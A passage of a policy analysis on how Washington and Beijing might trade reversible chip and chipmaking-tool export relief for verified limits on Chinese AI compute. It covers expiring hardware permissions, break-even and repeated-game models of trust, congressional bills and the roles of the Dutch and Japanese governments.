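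Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, doubt that engineers would learn this much from having a machine. They wrote after the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one of the company's EUV scanners had reached China, which ASML denied. In their view, engineers could study such a machine's components and some of its design choices, but would not acquire ASML's experience of making thousands of processes work together, its supplier relationships or its maintenance skills.

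Their argument is strongest for EUV. Immersion scanners are simpler, and Chinese fabs have operated them for years, so data from hundreds of working machines could provide some of the experience that engineers can't get by dismantling one. But @lithos_graphein also says that China's attempts to build advanced scanners have failed for nearly two decades. More data would probably shorten the next attempt but wouldn't guarantee success.

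Ending servicing would also deprive outsiders of information. Fouquet said that ASML can know a machine's condition accurately only by maintaining it. Under an agreement, its engineers' reports could help inspectors check declared scanner hours, though Beijing might then treat the engineers as inspectors and restrict their visits. Washington would lose this check as soon as it ended servicing.

### Leasing, small lots and rationed parts

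Leasing keeps a concession reversible only if the equipment stays outside China. In 2022 Western companies cancelled their aircraft leases in Russia, but Russian airlines kept more than 400 of the planes. China could likewise keep leased chips or scanners on its territory. If the chips were in an American company's data centre abroad, the operator could close the customer's account. Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, which would route Chinese customers through large US cloud companies, is therefore one of the easiest forms of relief to reverse.

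Delivering chips in small lots would limit what China kept if the deal failed early, but this protection shrinks with each delivery. Suppose Washington agreed to sell two million chips over two years, and China expelled the inspectors after three months. Under the chip-year formula, China would keep 9.5 million chip-years of use if Washington had delivered all the chips at the start, and about 1.2 million if it had delivered only a first quarterly lot of 250,000.

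Rationing would work best for spare parts. If a fab had a year's supply for running the example scanner normally, it could make 216,000 H100-equivalents before its output began to fall. A month's supply would allow only 18,000. Suppliers could ship each new part in exchange for the worn one, so a fab could not exaggerate its needs and store the surplus. Suppliers would also have to keep their stocks outside China, where Beijing could not seize them, and the fab would lose some production while it waited for deliveries.

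The exporting governments would first need control over the parts. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*, Judith Huismans of RAND Europe says that the Dutch government had no control over the parts exports in that case. She suggests that controlling parts would give governments more options without ending all of ASML's exports to China. Parts could also reach China through other countries. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes an American toolmaker's etching chamber that could not legally be exported to China from the United States but could be from Malaysia, as long as no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it.

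### Chips that need periodic authorisation

A chip that stopped working unless someone renewed its permission would be almost as easy to withdraw as a rented one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the sealed box with a second processor that could also help track chips. This "guarantee processor" would inspect all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. If someone tried to open the box, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

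Under a bargain, authorisation could work like this:

1. Each chip arrives with permission to run for three months.
2. If inspectors report that China is complying, the authority that the two governments have chosen signs a new permission.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signature and lets the chip run for another three months.
4. If no valid permission arrives in time, the processor blocks the chip.

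In the earlier example, China had 2 million chips at the cut-off, with 8 million chip-years of use left in them. With three-month permissions, it could get at most 500,000 chip-years from them after the cut-off.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these controls is technically feasible, but warn that early versions might be less secure and support only simple rules. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's protections did not yet cover work shared among several chips. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that controls able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might take only months. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the chips were already being tracked. An agreement in 2027 would therefore probably have to begin with ordinary chips, which Washington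 could not switch off.

China would have good reason to refuse these chips. Washington could withhold permission during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, even if China had kept to the AI agreement. The Chinese regulator's complaints about the H20 already included remote shutdown. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also expect governments to fear hidden flaws and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

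Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from rival countries could design the system together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They suggest this duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both sides would also watch production and take apart a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

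Designing the chips jointly could reduce the fear of a hidden flaw, but the openly agreed power to stop them would remain. If two processors had to agree before a chip could run, each government might even have a way to stop it. Petrie and colleagues consider rules that would permanently allow certain uses. An expired chip might then still run in small groups, for hospitals or ordinary businesses, but not in a cluster large enough for frontier training. China would risk less by buying such chips, and Washington could still withdraw the use that worried it most.

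The draft treaty allows remote deactivation if the council cannot verify compliance, but the council's proactive decisions require consensus, so China could probably block an order to disable its own chips. Permissions that expire by default would avoid that veto, since Washington would only have to refuse a renewal.

### The break-even condition

Whether a concession is worth making depends on how likely the deal is to last as well as on what Washington could recover. Let p be the chance that it holds, V the value to Washington of verified limits on Chinese AI, and C the full cost of the relief. Let r be the share of that cost Washington would avoid if the deal failed. The relief would then cost C if the deal held and (1 − r)C if it failed, so Washington should accept if

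pV > C[1 − r(1 − p)]

The table shows how large V must be, as a multiple of C.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.2 | 5C | 3.4C | 1.8C |
| p = 0.5 | 2C | 1.6C | 1.2C |
| p = 0.8 | 1.25C | 1.15C | 1.05C |

Reversibility matters most when a deal is likely to fail. Even if Washington could fully withdraw the relief, granting it would be worthwhile only if V exceeded C, because Washington would still incur all of C if the deal succeeded.

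The chip example shows roughly how large r could be. Selling a million chips a year for five years would provide 25 million chip-years of use. If the deal failed after two years, ordinary chips already delivered would provide China with 10 million chip-years, and Washington would have withheld the other 15 million, so r would be 0.6. If the chips also needed three-month permissions, China would get at most 2.5 million chip-years, and r would be at least 0.9. At p = 0.5, the break-even value would fall from 2C to 1.4C with yearly deliveries alone, and to 1.1C with permissions as well. If the deal failed only after all the chips had arrived, r would be zero for ordinary chips and at least 0.45 for chips that needed permission.

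This simple model assumes that failure is a single event that Washington notices at once. If China cheated secretly, Washington would keep supplying chips and servicing, and r would be lower than it looked. The model also assumes that Washington would withdraw the relief, which depends on political will as well as technology.

It also leaves out the difficulty of restoring lost access. Chip deliveries could resume within weeks of a settlement, but inspectors could not recover a lost count, as Iran's case showed. A government that had slowed its own AI companies because it trusted the count would have paid for that trust. If K is this extra cost of failure, the condition becomes

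pV > C[1 − r(1 − p)] + (1 − p)K

With p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and K equal to 0.4C, V would have to exceed 1.6C instead of 1.2C.

Raising r could also reduce V, because China would value revocable relief less and might grant less access for it. At p = 0.5, raising r from 0 to 0.8 would lower the break-even value by 40 per cent. If it also reduced V by more than 40 per cent, Washington would be further from an acceptable deal.

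China could expel inspectors if the deal failed, but the other side would still know where China's chips were and how good SMIC's yields had been. Beijing might therefore insist on something lasting in return for that information. A shipment of ordinary H200s would be a reasonable match for an initial chip registry, since neither side could recover what it had given. Servicing would suit continuing access, such as cameras and wafer counters in the fabs, because each government could stop its side of the exchange within days.

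## Whether each side could trust the other to keep its promise

Export-control relief that Washington can withdraw within days is safer for Washington to grant but harder for Beijing to rely on. Washington has the same problem with verification cameras that Beijing can unplug. Both governments could want an agreement and still refuse it because each expects the other to break it later.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) explained that two states can fail to reach a deal they both prefer to fighting because one would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority could enforce it. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep accepting today's terms, so its rival may prefer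 no deal.

Chipmaking tools would shift power towards China and inspections would shift it towards Washington, so each government could later be tempted to break its promises. Once SMIC had installed a dozen new scanners and learned to run them, China would need further relief less and would lose less by closing its fabs to inspectors. After a year of visits, Washington could restore the controls and use what the inspectors had learned to aim them better. Even if neither government plans to do this when it signs, the deal can fail because one foresees that the other will be tempted.

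Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a penalty large enough to deter a government today may look trivial once that government is much stronger. They add that a government's aims can change, because new people take office or because the same people come to want more. Both warnings apply to a chip deal. Losing ASML's engineers would hurt Beijing in 2027 but perhaps not in 2032, and in January 2029 a new president will inherit any promise President Trump makes.

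### A worked example

Repeating the exchange every year can solve the problem, because a government that cheats loses the benefits of all later rounds. Suppose China gains *b* each year from the relief. If it cheats, it gains an extra *g* once, but the relief then ends for good. Its discount factor, δ, is how much it values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now.

- Complying is worth b + δb + δ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − δ).
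- Cheating is worth b + g.

China therefore complies if its discount factor, δ, is at least g/(b + g). With b = 1 and g = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If China's discount factor were 0.9, it would comply, because complying would be worth 10 and cheating only 4.

That calculation assumes Washington always keeps its word. If there is only an 80 per cent chance each year that it will, China has to multiply 0.9 by 0.8, which gives 0.72, and the deal fails even though China is as patient as before and has no new reason to cheat. For the deal to hold, Washington would need to be at least 83 per cent reliable each year. That is not an extreme demand, because a deal that just meets it has slightly less than an even chance of lasting a four-year presidential term.

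| Case, with b = 1 and δ = 0.9 | Complying is worth | Cheating is worth | China's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington always keeps its word; g = 3 | 10 | 4 | Comply |
| 80 per cent chance each year; g = 3 | 3.6 | 4 | Cheat |
| 80 per cent chance; instalments cut g to 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | Comply |
| 80 per cent chance; g = 3, but relief returns a year after Washington breaks its word | 8.5 | 4 | Comply |

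Instalments, or tranches, make the deal work in the third case because China has less to gain by cheating. They must reduce *g* to have this effect, though. If Washington delivered the same relief quarterly but China's main gain from cheating came from a secret data centre, *g* would still be 3 while each quarter's relief would be worth only 0.25. The threshold would then be 0.923 a quarter, and the deal would still narrowly fail because a yearly factor of 0.72 is equivalent to 0.921 a quarter.

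In the last case, a repair procedure restores relief a year after each American lapse. Complying is then worth more than twice as much to China as cheating, even though Washington is no more reliable. For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that relief would return, and relief would still have to end permanently if China cheated.

The same formula applies to Washington, but Washington's temptation to break its promise grows as the inspectors learn more. Suppose verified access is worth 1 a year to Washington, and restoring the controls with the inspectors' help would bring a one-off gain of 0.5 if it did so after the first year, or 2 if it did so after the third. The discount factor Washington needs for keeping its promise to be worthwhile then rises from 0.33 to 0.67. A president about to leave office might have a lower discount factor than that.

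Patience makes promises easier to keep but harder to agree on, as Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The longer a deal will last, the more its terms matter, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. In the example, suppose China could raise its yearly gain from 1 to 1.2 by delaying the deal for a year. Waiting would be better for China if 1.2 × δ is more than 1, so it would wait if δ were 0.9 but not if it were 0.75. Beijing may already feel it can wait. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi's position had improved.

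### Washington's record since April 2025

Beijing can judge the Trump administration's reliability by its repeated changes to chip policy. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the administration said it would let sales resume.

The quickest reversal followed a truce reached in Geneva in May 2025, when US and Chinese officials agreed to ease their tariff fight and China was to relax its controls on rare earths. At about the same time, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American rules. According to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, Beijing was furious and said this undermined the truce. The American trade negotiators may not have known about the warning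 in advance. Before the next talks, in London in June, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. It lifted both restrictions after China promised more regular mineral exports.

| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales by requiring licences | Reversed in July |
| May 2025 | Warned against using Ascend chips anywhere | Beijing said it undermined the truce |
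| May–June 2025 | Restricted chip-design software and ethane | Lifted after the London talks |
| August 2025 | Asked for 15 per cent of H20 revenue | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| September 2025 | Extended controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspended after China restricted rare earths |
| December 2025 | Offered the H200 for a 25 per cent share | Still under licence a year later |
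| November 2026 | Restricted rented computing | The trade truce survived |

The purpose of the London restrictions is clearest in the case of ethane. Ethane has little military use and many countries sell it, so Just Security concludes that Washington restricted it simply to gain leverage. The tactic achieved that aim, but it also taught Beijing that Washington will impose a control in order to trade it away. China might then suspect that any new restriction was a bargaining device and wait for Washington to lift it.

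Beijing also disputes that it received some of the concessions. American officials linked the resumption of H20 sales to rare earths, but Chinese officials said that Washington had acted alone and that China had not asked for the change. If China does not accept that relief is part of an exchange, it has no reason to think it owes anything in return. A verification bargain would need a single text, signed by both governments, that lists each concession and what the other side must do in return.

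The revenue shares added a legal risk. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the controls forbids charging for licence applications. A court could therefore have struck down the revenue share on which the H20 licences depended. The H200 arrangement reduces this risk by collecting the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

The October 2025 truce was a more balanced exchange. On 9 October China announced that its rare-earth controls would also cover some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump responded the next day by threatening 100 per cent tariffs from 1 November. At the end of the month the two governments suspended most of these measures for a year. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) noted that they renewed the truce only briefly in September 2026. It expires on 10 January, so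 both sides have little future cooperation to lose by breaking it.

The latest test of trust was the November 2026 rule on rented computing, which BIS announced on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump had also threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. The same report describes an open split in his government. Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist the Singapore company Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. Trump called both positions acceptable and said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which side would control the licences next year.

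Yet the truce held. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. They made no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Four times since May 2025, Washington has added a restriction during a truce, and each time the two governments have kept or repaired the truce. This pattern is closer to the last case in the worked example than to the second.

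These episodes are less useful for judging whether Washington would keep a promise of relief, because most of the reversals loosened controls. Better evidence is that Washington ended relief without showing that the recipient had broken the terms, both when it withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018 and when it revoked standing import permission for foreign-owned fabs in China in 2025. Beijing could reasonably put the yearly chance of American compliance below the 83 per cent that the example requires, though the record is too short and varied to support a specific figure.

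Just Security recommends that Washington separate the controls it considers essential from those it would trade. This would also help a verification bargain, because an official list of tradable items, such as servicing for older scanners, would show Beijing what was on offer and reassure allies about everything else.

### What a president can promise alone

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a president can loosen or tighten most chip controls through BIS without a vote in Congress and usually without first seeking public comment, so relief can be arranged and canceled quickly. Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the November rule gives the commerce secretary further discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

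Even a president who keeps a promise of export relief cannot make companies sell the chips. A licence allows Nvidia to sell but does not require it to, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. Iran had a similar complaint about European banks. If relief consisted of chips, the agreement should therefore count chips delivered rather than licences issued.

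Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that this was his first sign of support. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

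The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced ones. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported chips are tracked. Negotiators have softened the servicing ban in the third bill, the MATCH Act, so companies such as ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

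| Decision | President's power now | Power if the bills pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License H200s | BIS decides each case | Congress has 30 days to block the licence |
| Offer Blackwell chips | BIS could raise the ceiling | None until about mid-2028 |
| Offer chips without tracking | BIS could allow it | The law requires tracking or stock checks |
| Allow ASML to service restricted tools | The Dutch government decides | BIS must approve too |
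| Withdraw relief | BIS can act alone | BIS can still act alone |

The last row matters most for trust because the bills would make relief harder to grant but no harder to withdraw. Beijing would face more people who could stop the relief, without gaining anyone who could protect it. If each quarterly lot of H200s needed its own licence, Congress would have four chances a year to interrupt the exchange. The president would have some protection because, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can generally overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that he can veto.

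The change to the servicing rules could help a bargain. A licence requirement would let Washington offer servicing by granting ASML renewable three-month permissions, whereas an outright ban would have forced it to seek a new law first.

Administration officials would rather keep their discretion. *Lutnick joins Trump's China trip as Congress moves to tighten chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying "We have all the rules we need" and reports his view that the legislation is unnecessary because the problem is enforcement. The measures could still drop out of the final text, as a similar one did in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to remove it from that year's defence bill. The Nvidia scandal has since weakened the case for selling to China, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports all three bills alongside their Republican sponsors.

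Beijing denounced the plan to add the bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the bills pass during a truce, Chinese officials may see this as another broken understanding, even if the president didn't support them. A president who wanted a bargain would have to tell Beijing which promises Congress could still undo.

### Why Dutch and Japanese consent matters

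Washington cannot promise China ASML's scanners or engineers without the Dutch government's cooperation, or Tokyo Electron's machines without Japan's. It would also need both governments to cut China off later. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes how the MATCH Act would let BIS claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology if the two governments refused to match American rules.

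The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act partly because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips, and is seeking support across Europe, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the bill could stop ASML from doing business in China at all. Up to $9 billion of the company's sales could be at risk.

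If Beijing expects The Hague to resist American pressure and keep ASML's engineers working whatever happens in Washington, it can put more trust in an American promise of continued servicing. The same Dutch resistance would make it harder for Washington to threaten to withdraw that servicing. American reversals add to this difficulty. Just Security argues that allies will be less willing to adopt strict controls if they think Washington may later trade those controls away.

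Chinese law could make withdrawal even harder. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company risks heavy penalties if it drops a contract because of another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If the US and Dutch governments suspended servicing after a breach of the agreement, ASML might have to choose between breaking Dutch law and breaking Chinese law. To avoid this, the agreement could state that a suspension under its terms is not a breach of contract. China would also have to exempt such suspensions from the decrees before the first engineer arrived.

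### China's record and its rare earths

China's record is mixed too. In the January 2020 trade deal, it promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that China bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but not most of it. China also agreed to end-use checks in 2004, but these had nearly stopped by 2022 and resumed only when Chinese companies faced penalties.

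Other evidence is more encouraging. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and the United States, the European Union and Japan later challenged its export limits at the World Trade Organization. China lost in 2014 and ended the quotas at the start of 2015. It has also admitted international inspectors to commercial chemical plants since the late 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans members from trading some chemicals with non-members. This may be the closest case of China accepting inspections under an agreement that also governs access to trade. The comparison is limited, though, because chip inspectors would examine an industry China is trying to lead rather than check for a weapon it says it does not want.

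On this record, Beijing would be more likely to delay inspectors than to expel them openly. It might take 90 days to approve a visit, or ask for another meeting about where a camera should go. Washington would probably break an agreement more visibly, by publishing a rule. The agreement should therefore treat a long delay as a breach. For example, if China had five days to admit inspectors and did not, the next delivery would stop automatically on the sixth day, without anyone having to prove why the visit had not happened.

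China's strongest protection against an American breach is its control of rare earths. It refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which are used in cars, missiles and chipmaking tools. After China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, its magnet exports fell sharply, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week for lack of parts. The United States soon agreed to trade away its newest export controls.

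In the worked example, a reliable penalty reduces what Washington gains by breaking its word. Suppose Washington would gain 2 by restoring the controls after three years, but Beijing would respond by cutting rare-earth supplies, which would reduce that gain by 1.5, to 0.5. The discount factor Washington needs to keep its promise would then fall from 0.67 back to 0.33. The threat of retaliation could therefore make an American promise more believable, as long as Beijing retaliated only after a breach.

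China restricted rare earth exports in response to US tariffs in April 2025 and to the US rule on subsidiaries that October, and analysts expect it to limit raw materials again if the MATCH Act passes. If Washington expects such restrictions whether or not it keeps an AI agreement, the threat of them gives it no extra reason to comply. So China would have to promise steady supplies for as long as the United States complied, much as Washington would promise steady servicing.

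Each side's leverage will also shrink. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, which plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Refining the scarcer heavy rare earths outside China will probably take longer. China's chip industry is becoming less dependent on foreign tools. Each government's promise may therefore be most believable in the next few years, while both can still hurt each other.

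### Making the promises easier to keep

#### Smaller steps and less exposure

Phased relief limits what China could gain by cheating. Washington's temptation to cheat comes from the information it would receive, so the agreement should release that in stages too. China could begin by handing over a digital fingerprint of each entry in its chip registry, which is a short code calculated from the entry and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the chip's location, but China could not change the entry later without producing a different code.

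Inspectors would then choose 300 entries at random. China would reveal only those entries and their random numbers, and the inspectors would check the codes and visit the chips. They would be as likely to catch false entries as in the earlier sampling example. If the registry listed a million chips, Washington would learn the location of 0.03 per cent of them in each round of inspections. This method would not find unlisted chips. Repeated visits would also eventually reveal the largest data centres, though satellites can already see many of them.

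#### Laws and treaties

Congress could make relief harder to withdraw by reversing the bias in the pending bills. A law could require BIS to license each lot of chips unless the inspectors reported a breach, and require the president to get Congress's approval before stopping deliveries for any other reason. Beijing would then depend less on one person's decision. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that would take time and give China warning.

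A treaty may be no firmer. Although it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in 2023 by barring presidents from leaving without the consent of the Senate or of Congress as a whole. A chip treaty could include a similar clause, but two-thirds of the Senate seems unlikely to vote for such a treaty while Congress is trying to tighten the controls.

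A law could also forbid BIS to use inspection records when it decides whom to blacklist. A similar law already forbids the Census Bureau, another part of the Commerce Department, to give people's answers to enforcement agencies. But Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and the bureau gave the authorities information about Japanese Americans. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that a rule for BIS would survive a crisis over Taiwan.

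Public promises alone would add little trust. Patell and Guest say a leader can "tie hands" by making a commitment so openly that breaking it damages the country's reputation. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They give more weight to measures that remove an option altogether. China's fingerprint registry does this on a small scale, because Washington never receives the locations and so cannot misuse them.

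#### Guarantees from allies

The Dutch and Japanese governments could promise that servicing would continue as long as the inspectors confirmed China's compliance, even if Washington walked away. Europe tried something similar for Iran and failed because its banks and companies feared American penalties. The Dutch guarantee would have a stronger basis because ASML makes the machines and employs most of the engineers, but ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could block the supply of an important part. The guarantee would be much more credible if the United States agreed in advance not to use its authority over foreign goods to block servicing that the inspectors had approved.

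Allies could also protect Washington by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension. If the Netherlands and Japan did so, China could not avoid a suspension by offering ASML a large order. Both governments would want to vote on the inspectors' findings and to join the talks early enough to influence them.

#### Ending the agreement

An agreement with a fixed end date could collapse early. If relief was certain to end for good in December 2030, China would lose nothing by cheating that month. Washington would expect this and might stop deliveries in the autumn, which would give China a reason to cheat in the summer. The two governments can make this less likely by agreeing to decide on renewal at that date instead of committing to end the agreement then.

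Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers such terms for a broader agreement that caps the computing used to train AI. He recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. He warns that companies expecting the limits to lapse would use the last months to prepare for a burst of development. The equivalent risk in a chip bargain is a rush to stockpile HBM and spare parts, which the small-lot and old-for-new rules would limit.

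Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement if it gives them no acceptable way to withdraw. He surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Some require a departing state to explain which extraordinary events forced it to leave. This requirement has not prevented disputes, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

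Finke suggests requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built. This would be fairly short by past standards, since only 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had notice periods of four months or less. A chip bargain would need terms on whether deliveries and inspections continue during those months. If deliveries continued, China could receive one or two more quarterly lots of 50,000 H200s after announcing its withdrawal. If inspections stopped at once, China would have four months to move its chips unobserved.

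A better rule would pause shipments of new chips and tools on the day of the notice but continue servicing and inspections until the notice period ended. Continued servicing by ASML's engineers would give Beijing a reason to leave the cameras on. Inspectors could use the time for a final count, which would go out of date but would give both governments an agreed starting point if they resumed talks. The agreement could also set out how to restart the arrangement, for example by resuming relief 30 days after inspectors regained access and completed a new sample.
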